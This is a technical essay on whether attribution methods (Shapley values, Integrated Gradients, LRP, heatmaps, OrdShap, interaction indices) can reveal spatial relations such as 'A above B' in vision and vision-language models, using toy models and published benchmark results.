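R and C give the same output in all four runs on the original picture, so any method that uses only those runs must score them identically, not just Shapley values. Leave-one-out gives each shape a score of 1 in both models, and LIME fits the same line to both. A joint score for the pair of shapes would also be the same if it came from these four runs. R and C differ in how they respond to a role swap, which masking never performs.

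Integrated Gradients has the same limitation when the baseline is a black image. Let a and b be the brightness of the two shapes, from 0 for black to 1 for fully visible. Along the path from the baseline to the picture, both shapes brighten in place, so the path contains dim versions of A above B but no version of B above A. Smooth versions of R and C would output ab along this path, and P would output ½a + ½b. Each shape again scores ½ in every model.

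P is easier to separate from R and C. Leave-one-out gives its shapes ½ each instead of 1. LIME's linear model matches P exactly but misses R and C by ¼ on every run. *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (2017) defines a game as "inessential" if the value of every group is the sum of what its members achieve alone, as is the case for P. A poor linear fit therefore indicates that the shapes matter jointly, but not whether their order matters.

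The swap exposes C, but it doesn't separate P from R, because both drop from 1 to 0. P gets both pictures right without comparing the shapes, because in these pictures absolute position determines relative position. To separate P from R, we could put both shapes in the upper half. R would then output 1 with A above B and 0 with B above A, while P would output ½ in both cases.

Scores of ½ and ½ do rule out some models. If a model output 1 whenever A was present, A would score 1 and B would score 0. The equal scores are therefore evidence that both shapes contributed to the output, but they don't show how.

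### Products of two vectors

Neural networks represent shapes as vectors and not as simply present or absent. Let x be the vector of the upper shape and y the vector of the lower one. A simple way for a network to relate them is a bilinear score, which uses a learned matrix W:

f(x, y) = xᵀWy = Σᵢⱼ xᵢWᵢⱼyⱼ

Attention matches a query to a key with a bilinear score, xᵀWy, where x and y are the vectors for the two tokens. If W is not symmetric, swapping x and y can change the score, so the score can represent a relation with a direction, such as "A above B".

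Now apply Integrated Gradients with zero vectors as the baseline. The path runs through the points (αx, αy). The gradient of f with respect to its first argument is W times the second argument, which at each point of the path is αWy. The total score for the upper shape is therefore

∫₀¹ xᵀ(αWy) dα = ½xᵀWy = f/2

For the lower shape, the gradient along the path is αWᵀx, and the same calculation gives f/2. Both shapes therefore receive f/2 for every W and every pair of vectors. The equal-split rule of LRP also gives each shape f/2. Gradient times input gives each shape f, so the attributions sum to twice the output.

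The equal division comes from how Integrated Gradients treats products. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) shows that the method divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at the input (2, 2), the output is 2¹⁰¹, and x₁ receives 100/101 of it while x₂ receives 1/101. Shapley values would give each half. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), this rule and a continuity condition are together enough to distinguish Integrated Gradients from the other methods in a broad class. The method can therefore be sensitive to the form of an interaction, but only through the exponents. Each term of a bilinear score contains one component of x and one of y, both to the first power, so neither shape gets more credit for its role.

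A different baseline changes how f is divided between the two shapes, but the scores still don't capture the relation. If y is already in place and only x grows from zero, the upper shape receives all of f. The scores then reflect which shape was added last.

The same difficulty comes up with dual encoders such as CLIP. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) slightly overstates it by saying that Integrated Gradients is not applicable to these models because similarity arises from interactions between features of the two inputs. In the bilinear case, the method can be applied and its scores are complete, but each input's scores sum to half the output, so the totals add no information beyond the output itself. Some newer methods, such as the one in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023), instead divide the similarity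 among pairs of features, one from each input.

### What the picture under the heatmap adds

A defender of heatmaps can object that people don't read the two attribution scores on their own. They see the heatmap laid over the picture, which shows A on top. If A and B swap places, the combined image changes, so a reader can tell which is above the other.

But the picture would show the same layout with no heat on it. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as trivial if it doesn't rule out any of the functions the model could be, given what we already know about the model and its output on this input. By this definition, anything that depends only on the input, such as the picture's layout, is trivial even if it is true and relevant.

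A reader who combines the scores with the layout learns that the top and bottom shapes both contributed. This is true of R, C and P, so the picture helps the reader name the relation but not determine whether the model used it.

### Signs and swapped pairs

Another defense relies on the sign of the scores. Suppose a model outputs +1 for A above B, −1 for B above A, and 0 if either shape is missing. Each shape's Shapley value is ½ in the first arrangement and −½ in the second, so in the usual colors both shapes are red in the first and blue in the second. A reader who knows which output the map explains can learn to read red as "A above B".

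This works only if both maps explain the same output. If the software explains whichever answer the model gave, it explains "yes" for the first picture and "no" for the second, and both maps are red. This happens in the triangle example, where each picture's map explains a different class.

Even with a fixed output, the sign only repeats the model's answer. Each score is exactly half the output, so the map adds no information for anyone who knows the output. Günther and colleagues describe the extreme case, an "explanation" that is just the model's own prediction, which is perfectly faithful to the model but rules nothing out. The sign also fails to distinguish a model that relates the shapes from one that checks each shape's position separately. The second model could add ½ if A is in the upper half and subtract ½ if it is in the lower half, then do the reverse for B. Its scores would be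 ½ and ½ before the swap and −½ and −½ after it, the same as the relational model's.

Comparing the maps from a swapped pair of pictures is a better defense. For B above A, the Shapley values are ½ and ½ in C, and 0 and 0 in both R and P. R and C therefore have different maps for B above A, although their maps for A above B are the same. Together, the two maps give some evidence of what each model used, because they show that the arrangement affected R's output but not C's.

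In this example, though, the outputs alone would have distinguished R from C, since R's drops to 0 and C's stays at 1. The maps add more when the output doesn't change. For example, a model that outputs 1 if there is any shape in the upper half would, like C, output 1 for both arrangements, but its scores for A and B are 1 and 0 when A is on top, and 0 and 1 when B is. The maps show that this model's output depends on whether the upper half contains a shape, while C's depends on both shapes being present. Neither model uses the relation, and R and P still have identical pairs of maps, so a swapped pair narrows down the possibilities but doesn't identify the relational model.

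### Keeping the components

The bilinear calculation sums many numbers into one score per shape. A final defense of heatmaps is that these numbers can be kept separate instead. The gradient for the upper shape is the vector Wy and the gradient for the lower shape is Wᵀx, and these generally differ even though the summed scores are equal.

To see how much they preserve, we can compare three choices of W with A = (1, 2) and B = (3, 1). All three give an output of 5 when A is on top.

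| | Rows of W | Score for each shape | Gradient for A | Gradient for B | Output for B above A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W₁ | (0, −1) and (1, 0) | 2.5 | (−1, 3) | (2, −1) | −5 |
| W₂ | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2.5 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | 5 |
| W₃ | (1.8, −2.4) and (−0.4, 2.2) | 2.5 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | −5 |

Swapping the shapes reverses the sign of W₁'s output but doesn't change W₂'s, because W₂ multiplies matching components and adds the products. The two have different gradients but the same summed scores. Under Integrated Gradients, the two components of A score −0.5 and 3 with W₁, and 1.5 and 1 with W₂. Both pairs add up to 2.5.

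W₃ shows the limit of this approach. For A above B, it has the same gradients as W₂ in every component, and the same Integrated Gradients scores. After the swap, however, W₂ outputs 5 and W₃ outputs −5. The gradient for A determines the model's output when any other vector replaces A and B stays fixed, and the gradient for B does the same for replacements of B with A fixed. A swap replaces both at once, and the gradients for one picture don't determine the output in that case.

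Unsummed gradients therefore preserve more information about how the model treats each shape, and they can separate some relational models from some that ignore order, though not in general. They are also no longer a heatmap. A reader would have to interpret a vector for every part of the input, which in a language model can mean thousands of numbers per word.

### The impossibility theorem and its scope

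The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues on complete and linear methods is too narrow to settle the question. It concerns how the output varies as one feature j of a fixed input x moves up to a distance δ from its current value. A user has two candidate behaviors in mind, such as rising and falling, and tries to tell them apart by applying a rule, possibly a randomized one, to the attribution scores alone.

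Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Specificity is the probability that it correctly recognizes the first behavior, for whichever model with that behavior is hardest to recognize. Sensitivity is the corresponding worst-case probability for the second behavior. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any complete and linear method, and any rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin achieves ½ for both, which already reaches this limit.

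The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline distribution gives some weight to values outside the interval of radius δ. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that follow either candidate behavior inside the interval and continue as straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption.

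A one-dimensional example shows the idea of the proof. Let the input be 0, the baseline 2, and δ = 1. By completeness, the score is f(0) − f(2). One model rises linearly from −1 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 1, then falls to 0 at x = 2. The other is the negative of the first. Both have f(0) = 0 and f(2) = 0, so both get a score of zero, although one rises at the input and the other falls. By changing the slope between 1 and 2, we could give either model any score without affecting its behavior near the input.

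Attribution methods can also fail on trained networks, not just on these constructed models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then tested whether attribution scores could predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

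The theorem concerns one feature moving within an interval, not relations, and a role swap in a picture changes many pixels by large amounts. Bilodeau and colleagues do prove a version for groups of features, but it requires the behavior in question to be a sum of separate effects, g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) and so on. Model P has that form, but R does not. The theorem also covers only methods that are complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the plain gradient, which falls outside it, can always detect whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided the changes are small enough. W₂ and W₃ are consistent with that result, since their outputs respond alike to small changes and differ only after the swap.

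The logic of the proof still carries over, however. Suppose a user sees scores of ½ and ½ and guesses, with probability p, that the model's output would change under a swap. The guess is right about R with probability p and about C with probability 1 − p. If both models are possible, the two worst-case probabilities sum to at most 1, as in the theorem. Here the result doesn't depend on completeness or linearity, because it applies to any score computed from the four masked and unmasked runs. But it is a worst-case result. If training makes networks like C rare, a user who knows this can do better than chance, although the extra accuracy comes from that knowledge and not from the scores.

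*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) misdescribes Bilodeau and colleagues' result as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP has both properties. The paper's own theorem is about rankings of strongly correlated features. Retraining a model from a different random seed can reverse the order of two such features, so no ranking can be true to each model, stable across retraining and free of ties. This is a problem for judging which feature matters more, but it doesn't bear on whether scores can express how two features are related.

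Günther and colleagues' results bear more directly on the question because they show how much depends on prior knowledge of the model. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be, measured by how well functions from that set can fit random labels. SHAP scores are not informative about decision trees in general, but they are if the trees are known to be shallow. The proofs cover tabular data, but the three-model example behaves similarly. Scores of ½ and ½ identify the model if we already know that it either detects A alone or checks whether A is above B, but not if it could also be model C.

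Users without such knowledge can instead query the model repeatedly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided that the output can't change too steeply. Distinguishing R from C takes only one extra run, on the swapped picture.

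## What do heatmaps show when models answer spatial questions?

The argument in principle relied on small models whose workings we know. But we rarely know what a trained model computes, so researchers score its heatmaps indirectly. *CREG* measures whether the heat lies in the direction the question asks about. An older test, CLEVR-XAI, measures whether the heat lies on the right objects.

### A compass around the reference object

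Take the question "Where is the cup relative to the bottle?", with the options left, right, above and below. The bottle is the reference and the cup is the target. In *CREG*, Tan, Feng and Du center a compass on the reference and divide the picture into eight sectors of 45° each. If cell i of the heatmap has score rᵢ and lies at distance ρᵢ from the center of the compass, the share of heat in sector k is

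Pₖ = (Σ rᵢ · exp(−ρᵢ² / 2σ²) over cells in sector k) / (the same sum over all cells)

The exponential reduces the weight of heat far from the reference, and σ is 1.2 times the distance between the two objects. The compass points to the middle of the sector with the largest share. The direction error is the angle between this peak and the true direction from reference to target, measured the short way round:

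error = |((θpeak − θtrue + 180°) mod 360°) − 180°|

The error ranges from 0° to 180°, and randomly scattered heat gives about 90°. Because the compass has only eight directions, even heat concentrated on the target gives an average error of about 11° when the true directions are evenly spread.

Tan and colleagues used three sets of photographs with boxes around the objects: 240 from VSR, a benchmark of spatial captions, 300 from the COCO collection, and 296 from Visual Genome. VSR has no boxes of its own, so they matched its object names to COCO's, which worked for only a fifth of the eligible test examples. The main model was Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model from 2024.

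Attention rollout multiplies attention weights through the layers, and Transformer Attribution also weights them by gradients. Grad-CAM weights activations late in the vision encoder by their gradients. RISE averages the results of removal tests over random masks, with 150 masks per picture here. The contrastive method multiplies gradients by activations to explain the gap between the correct option's score and that of the highest-scoring wrong option. The "box only" map, included for comparison, spreads heat evenly inside the target's box without using the model.

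| Direction error for Qwen2-VL-7B | VSR | COCO-Pairs | VG-Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box only | 32.7° | 15.0° | 14.2° |
| Transformer Attribution | 61.1° | 49.4° | 49.2° |
| RISE | 62.0° | 56.9° | 47.1° |
| Grad-CAM | 63.1° | 53.5° | 54.8° |
| Contrastive gradient × activation | 71.0° | 66.3° | 52.9° |
| Attention rollout | 74.8° | 76.1° | 72.0° |
| Integrated Gradients (60 examples per set) | 75.3° | 79.1° | 90.7° |
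| Random heat | 89.9° | 94.2° | 91.4° |

The best methods do better than chance, but their errors are 28° to 34° larger than the box's. Transformer Attribution comes within 45° of the true direction on 49% of the VSR examples, 62% of COCO-Pairs and 68% of VG-Spatial, compared with about 25% for random heat. Three other models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, gave similar results. On each, Grad-CAM had the lowest error of the three methods compared, between 51° and 67°.

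The gap doesn't depend much on the details of the compass. Replacing the peak with an average direction lowered the error from 56.0° to 49.5° on 200 COCO-Pairs examples, but it didn't change the ranking of the methods or close the gap to the box. Randomly shifting the centers of both boxes by around 50 pixels changed the models' errors by at most 3.7°, but added 24.2° to the error of a control that used the box centers directly. This suggests that the heat is too diffuse for the objects' exact positions to matter.

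### Do the maps follow the question?

A heatmap could point toward the target because of the question, or because the target is large, central or otherwise noticeable. Tan and colleagues ran three diagnostics to distinguish between these explanations.

The first, target intervention, kept the picture fixed and explained the score of a different answer, for example "left" instead of "right". The compasses for opposite answers were almost identical, with a divergence of 0.004 on a scale where 0 means no difference. They agreed with the answer being explained 24.9% of the time, against 25% by chance. But a compass that always pointed at the target would also agree with exactly one of the four answers, so 25% doesn't show that a map is bad. A cup on the right is evidence for "right" and against "left", so a map of the evidence could reasonably highlight it for both answers. Some of the methods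 also discard the sign that would distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it.

A related test swapped the roles of the two objects in the question. The peak moved by 98.5° on average, with a spread of 52.7°, which *CREG* interprets as some sensitivity to the question. But the swap reverses the direction from reference to target, so a peak that followed the roles would move by 180°. Two peaks drawn at random from the eight sectors would differ by 90° on average, with a spread of about 55°. The observed change is close to this random result, so it is weak evidence that the heat tracks the roles.

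The second diagnostic, centre randomization, moved the compass to other places in the picture and measured the direction to the target from there. If the heat were organized around the reference, the true center should give the lowest error. Instead, the error on COCO-Pairs fell from 58.1° to 54.0° with random centers and to 49.0° with centers in the background. VG-Spatial showed the same pattern. As the paper acknowledges, heat concentrated on the target would also produce this result, since it lies in the right direction from any center. The true center may have done worse because heat on the reference lies close to the middle of the compass, where it gets the most weight and its direction means little.

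The third diagnostic, variance partition, kept one object in place and moved the other to separate changes in direction from changes in location. Direction accounted for 1.3% of the variation in the compass and location for 6.9%. Most of the variation depended on which picture was used.

Better answers didn't reliably bring better-directed maps either. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on 201 examples in three ways, rewarding a correctly directed compass, heat on the target, or internal representations that separate the four relations. Accuracy on VSR rose from 55% to between 71% and 75%, but the direction error also rose, from 61.1° to 61.7° with the compass reward, 70.0° with the heat reward and 65.2° with the representation reward. The heat reward used a simpler attribution method than the evaluation did, so any improvement measured by the simpler method may not have carried over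 to the evaluation.

The comparison across generations is also mixed. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 72% of the VSR questions correctly, but its error was 69.5°, compared with 61.1° for Qwen2-VL-7B. These errors are from each model's best method, which differs between the two. When Grad-CAM is used for every model, the error on VSR still rose over three generations, from 63.1° to 66.8° to 69.5°, but on VG-Spatial it fell slightly, from 54.8° to 53.0° to 51.3°.

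### Does a good map have to point at the target?

The box does best in the table although it contains no information about the model, so the compass may favor maps that only locate the target. Tan and colleagues checked this with synthetic maps. The error was 11.5° with heat on the target alone, 12.3° with equal heat on both objects, and 12.5° with a row of hot spots between them. They conclude that the compass doesn't favor target-only maps. But because the errors are so close, the compass also doesn't separate those maps from ones that include the reference or the space between the objects. A model that found the cup and ignored the bottle could therefore get a nearly perfect score.

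They also injected heat 90° away from the target. Once the injected heat made up about 30% of the mixture, the compass pointed toward it in 63% of cases. This confirms that the compass can detect where heat lies, though not whether the model compared two positions.

Conversely, an accurate map might not point at the target, for example because the model may have answered incorrectly. Qwen2-VL-7B was right on 55% of the VSR examples and 42% of VG-Spatial, so about half of those maps are for wrong answers. If the model confused the cup with a nearby jar, heat on the jar would be accurate.

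A model may answer correctly while relying little on the target's own part of the input. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to locate objects in 614 photographs and name the relation between them. After the vision encoder had processed each picture, they replaced the target's tokens with an average image token. The model's accuracy at locating the target fell from 84.5% to 19.6%, but its accuracy on relations fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. Replacing the same number of random tokens lowered relation accuracy to 95.4%, so removing the target's tokens did hardly more harm than removing random ones. Widening the replaced area by one token on each side lowered relation accuracy to 89.7%, compared with 94.5% for random tokens.

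A removal test on these tokens would therefore put little heat on the target and somewhat more on its surroundings. The vision encoder mixes information between patches, so neighboring tokens may already contain what the model needs. But the target's positions still matter, since blocking attention to the objects' tokens in every layer harmed both tasks much more than blocking random tokens did.

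The information that decides an answer may also be something a heatmap cannot show. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) left every pixel in place and mirrored only the vision encoder's horizontal position codes. Three models then gave the answer for a mirrored picture on 84% to 93% of left–right questions, although cruder disturbances of the codes also changed many answers.

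For these reasons, the gap between the attribution methods and the box doesn't show that the maps misrepresent the model. *CREG* limits its conclusion to what attribution methods reveal and makes no claim about how models represent space internally. Still, someone who looked at these heatmaps without the picture would often get the direction wrong, even for models that answer well.

### CLEVR-XAI and the right objects

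Computer-generated pictures allow a more controlled test, because the generator records which objects each question refers to. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) created 10,000 scenes, each with three to ten geometric objects on a plain gray surface. They automatically generated 39,761 simple questions, each about one object, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and 100,000 complex questions, which can involve spatial relations, comparisons, counting and logical operators.

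For each question, a mask marks the pixels of the relevant objects. Mass accuracy is the share of all heat that falls inside the mask. Rank accuracy takes the K hottest pixels, where K is the size of the mask, and measures how many of them fall inside:

mass accuracy = heat inside the mask / total heat

rank accuracy = (K hottest pixels inside the mask) / K

Complex questions have no single correct mask, so Arras and colleagues made several. The narrowest includes only objects that must be identified uniquely to answer the question, which for "How many objects are left from the grey cube?" is just the cube. Wider masks add the objects that satisfy the final condition, or every set of objects selected in the steps to the answer. The widest contains all objects in the scene, whatever the question.

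The model was a Relation Network, which compares pairs of image locations in light of the question. It correctly answered 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones. The scores below cover only correct answers. For complex questions, they also exclude counting questions and those whose answer is that no such object exists. Each cell gives mass accuracy first and rank accuracy second.

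| | Simple questions, target object | Complex questions, uniquely identified objects | Complex questions, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 / 0.72 | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 / 0.53 | 0.67 / 0.49 | 0.97 / 0.74 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 / 0.31 | 0.39 / 0.25 | 0.53 / 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 / 0.17 | 0.15 / 0.22 | 0.34 / 0.42 |

On average, the masks in the three columns cover about 3%, 5% and 16% of the picture, and evenly spread heat would score roughly the same. LRP and Integrated Gradients score far higher, and their scores drop only slightly from simple to complex questions. These figures are favorable, however, because Arras and colleagues tuned each method to score as well as possible on the simple questions. Integrated Gradients reached 0.71 with the average color as its baseline, but only 0.27 with the usual black image.

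This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one from the compass test, where Grad-CAM was among the best methods and Integrated Gradients among the worst. The two tests use different models and pictures, but they also measure different things. Grad-CAM produces coarse maps, which can point in roughly the right direction while extending far outside a small object. Success on one test is therefore a poor predictor of success on the other.

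Arras and colleagues use questions about color to justify the masks. An object's color appears only on the object, so an accurate map should put its heat there. LRP's mass accuracy on these questions was 0.87, close to its 0.85 on simple questions overall. The same argument doesn't apply to "left of", which isn't a property of either object's pixels.

The masks also don't distinguish the object being asked about from the object used to locate it. Suppose a scene contains several cubes and spheres, and the question is "What size is the cube left of the blue sphere?" If that cube is red, the narrowest mask contains the red cube and the blue sphere. The mask is the same for "What size is the sphere right of the red cube?" if the blue sphere is the only one that qualifies, even though the two objects have swapped roles. Heatmaps that covered both objects would score perfectly on both questions,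 whether or not the heatmaps differed.

High scores on complex questions are still informative. If there are other cubes in the scene, the model needs the relation to select the red one, and heat on that cube instead of the others reflects the selection. *GridVQA-X* (2026) strengthens this kind of test by adding decoys that have the target's attributes but are in the wrong place. If the question asks for the number of red squares to the left of a blue circle, a model that counts every red square gets the wrong answer, so a correct answer is better evidence that the model used the relation. The ideal heatmap is still hard to define, because a model may need to examine the decoys to exclude them.

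### What else attracts heat

A heatmap might highlight a bright object with sharp edges regardless of what the model has learned about it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* by adding a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs. They trained one group of networks on data where the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, a second group where it appeared on half of each, and a third without it. Only the first group could learn to use the watermark as a clue, and those networks did, because their score for telling cats from dogs fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

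The heatmaps barely reflected this difference. Across five methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP, the watermark area received about twice the average heat when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained between 42% and 72% of the variation in heat, depending on the method and the groups compared. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% or 3%. An edge filter, which has no access to the network, produced similar maps.

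Clark and colleagues conclude that heat depends on how visually salient a feature is, largely independently of the model. This goes somewhat too far, because the networks trained without watermarks became slightly less accurate when watermarks appeared. The watermark therefore affected their outputs, and an accurate attribution should give it some heat even though it wasn't a useful clue.

A second experiment is harder to explain this way. They stored the same photographs with dark pixels as large numbers and bright pixels as small ones, and retrained the networks. Accuracy was about the same, but for SHAP and one version of LRP the watermark lowered the heat in its area instead of raising it. Integrated Gradients reversed in the same way in two of the three groups. Methods that multiply a slope by the distance from a baseline are sensitive to such choices, which is also why a black baseline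 did so badly on the gray scenes of CLEVR-XAI.

Salience could explain much of the heat that CLEVR-XAI finds on objects in general, since they stand out against a plain background, but it can't explain the scores on single objects. An edge filter gives the same map for every question about a picture, while LRP puts 85% of its heat on the target, which makes up only about 16% of the object pixels in an average scene. Salience is a more plausible explanation for the maps of photographs in *CREG*, where most of the variation came from the picture and the maps hardly changed with the answer being explained.

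## Do scores for positions or pairs of inputs recover the relation?

A heatmap scores patches but not their positions, so it can't show an effect like that of the mirrored position codes in Cui and colleagues' experiment. It also can't show what two objects contribute jointly. Newer methods add some of this missing information by scoring positions as well as contents, or by scoring inputs in pairs, but neither kind of score is enough on its own to show that a model used a relation.

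### Relevance for positions

Bakish and colleagues pointed out that earlier versions of LRP for transformers trace relevance back to words or patches but not to positional encodings. Their version, PA-LRP (positional-aware LRP), treats each input as a token plus its position and assigns relevance to each separately.

For learned encodings, which a model adds to the token vectors at the input, the rule is short. Let E be a token's vector, P the vector for its position, and R the relevance that arrives at their sum. In each component, the position receives

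R_P = P / (P + E) · R

and the token receives the rest, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the token contributes 3 and the position 1, a relevance of 8 divides into 6 and 2. Earlier methods left out the 2, so the scores no longer summed to the output. In three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer, positions accounted for between 9% and 22% of all relevance.

Rotary encodings rotate queries and keys instead of adding a vector. PA-LRP treats the rotation matrix as one factor of a product, so the equal-split rule gives it half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. Each token receives positional relevance this way in every layer.

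To show what earlier methods miss, Bakish and colleagues construct a tiny attention layer whose output depends only on the distance between two tokens. Standard LRP gives both tokens a score of zero, which Bakish and colleagues call unfaithful. Zero is the right score for the tokens' contents, which have no effect in this layer, but standard LRP gives no score for the distance.

PA-LRP calculates positional scores but then adds them to the other scores. A token's final relevance is the sum of the positive components of its own relevance and the positive components of its positional relevance in all layers, so each word or patch still gets one number. Of the models in the argument in principle, R checks whether A is above B, C checks only that both shapes are present, and P checks separately which half of the picture each shape is in. R and P use position but C doesn't, so separate positional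 scores might distinguish C from the other two. Once the scores are added, a reader can't tell whether A's relevance comes from its shape or its position.

Keeping only positive components also distorts the scores. If a position vector raises the output by 1 through one component and lowers it by 1 through another, it has no net effect but still adds 1 to the token's score.

PA-LRP did somewhat better than the strongest earlier LRP method in tests that delete or restore inputs in order of their scores. On one measure, where higher is better, the score rose from 0.779 to 0.796 for LLaMA-2 7B, tuned to judge movie reviews, and from 0.365 to 0.377 for LLaMA-3 8B on multiple-choice questions. With DeiT, PA-LRP kept the model's accuracy about 4 points higher on average when the least relevant patches were masked first, but it did worse than the earlier method in half the comparisons that masked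 the most relevant patches first. Positional relevance alone scored 0.771 and 0.374 on the two language tests, so it helps locate influential words. But none of the tests rearranged words or patches, so they don't measure whether the scores capture order.

### Changing the order

*OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of order directly by rearranging a model's inputs as well as masking them. It applies to sequences, such as the list of tests and drugs in a hospital stay. The method puts the items in a random order, masks a random subset, and measures how much the output changes when item i is unmasked. The score γ(i, ℓ) is the average of these changes over all orders that put item i in position ℓ, with the usual Shapley weights for the subsets. The scores form a table with a row for each item and a column for each position.

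Two numbers summarize each item's row in the table. Value importance is the row's average, which equals the item's Shapley value averaged over every order. Position importance is the slope of a straight line fitted through the row, so it is positive if the item raises the output more when it comes later.

In the OrdShap paper's toy example, someone draws three hats, a bag and two right-hand gloves from a pile, in that order. Each hat is worth 3 if it comes after the bag and nothing otherwise. Gloves have value only as a pair, so two right-hand gloves are worthless. Because the hats came before the bag, the total is zero and so is every Shapley value, even though the function depends on the hats and the bag. In the OrdShap table, a hat scores 0.3(ℓ − 1) at position ℓ, which rises from 0 in first place to 1.5 in last place. The bag scores 0.9(6 − ℓ), which falls from 4.5 to 0.

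Hill and colleagues trained classifiers on intensive-care records to predict deaths and long stays. When they moved items earlier or later as OrdShap's position importances suggested, the probability of the model's original prediction generally rose or held steady. Moves based on other methods' scores lowered it for most models. In one patient's record, SHAP gave a bedside glucose test a high score. OrdShap attributed most of that score to timing, because a late test pointed to a longer stay. OrdShap requires a lot of computation. Even ten items have about 3.7 billion combinations of order and subset, so in practice the scores are estimated from samples.

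Reordering the sentences in movie reviews barely changed the model's predictions. This is a reason not to interpret PA-LRP's positional relevance on such reviews as sensitivity to order, although the PA-LRP tests used different models and scored words instead of sentences. Also, most rearrangements of a sentence like "the dog bit the man" are ungrammatical, so a model's response to them may reveal little about how it processes the original.

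OrdShap also can't distinguish coming late from coming after something else. Imagine a function that simply adds 0.3(ℓ − 1) for each hat and 0.9(6 − ℓ) for the bag. It never compares a hat's position with the bag's, but its OrdShap table is the same. The same thing happens with the three models, treating the upper and lower halves of the picture as two positions:

| Model | A upper | A lower | B upper | B lower |
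|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| C | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| P | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |

These scores show that C ignores the arrangement, which no heatmap of the original picture could show. They also link each shape to a place, much as Smolensky's tensor products link fillers to roles. But R and P have identical tables, so the scores don't show whether a model compares the shapes' positions or checks each position separately.

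### Scores for pairs

An interaction score measures what two parts contribute together beyond their separate effects. For two shapes, it needs four runs of the model:

v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(nothing)

The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in 1999, extends this to inputs with n parts by averaging the difference over the other parts that may be present:

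Iᵢⱼ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! · (v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S))

The sum runs over every set S that contains neither i nor j. For R and C, each shape alone gives 0 and both give 1, so the index is 1. For P, each shape alone gives ½, so the index is 1 − ½ − ½ + 0 = 0. The index therefore distinguishes P from R, which OrdShap couldn't do, but it doesn't distinguish C from R.

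Scores for triples or larger groups don't distinguish C from R, because they too come from masked versions of the original picture. If we cut the two shapes into many patches and mask any subset of them, whatever remains of A is still above whatever remains of B. Every such score is therefore the same for R and C, as long as they recognize partly hidden shapes equally well.

The index is also symmetric, so exchanging i and j in the formula does not change its value. A high score for A and B indicates that the model used them jointly, but not which one it treated as the upper shape. If a relational model correctly answers "Is A above B?" for one picture and "Is B above A?" for the other, the index is 1 both times, even though the shapes have exchanged roles.

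Pair scores can contain more information when the parts are vectors. For the bilinear score xᵀWy, the component-wise gradients at one picture couldn't distinguish W₂, which ignores order, from W₃, which doesn't. The products xᵢWᵢⱼyⱼ, one for each pair of components, can. With A = (1, 2) above B = (3, 1), as before, they are:

| | Products for A's first component | Products for A's second component | Sum | Output for B above A |
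|---|---|---|---|---|
| W₁ | 0 and −1 | 6 and 0 | 5 | −5 |
| W₂ | 3 and 0 | 0 and 2 | 5 | 5 |
| W₃ | 5.4 and −2.4 | −2.4 and 4.4 | 5 | −5 |

In this case, the full set of second-order scores determines how the model treats the relation. No component of A or B is zero, so dividing each product by the two components involved recovers W, which determines the output after a swap. Adding the scores into one score for the pair loses this information, since all three sums are 5. Deep networks are harder because they are not bilinear, and derivatives at one input may not predict the output at a very different one.

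### Matching words to regions

Pair scores suit models with two encoders, such as CLIP, because the similarity of two vectors is a sum of products. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduced BiLRP, which passes relevance from pairs of neurons in one layer to pairs in the layer below. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) gives an equivalent calculation that is easier to run. Ordinary LRP explains each dimension k of the two embeddings Φ(x) and Φ(x′), and the resulting maps are then multiplied and added:

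BiLRP = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

For two images with d parts each, this gives d × d scores, which software usually draws as lines between the images.

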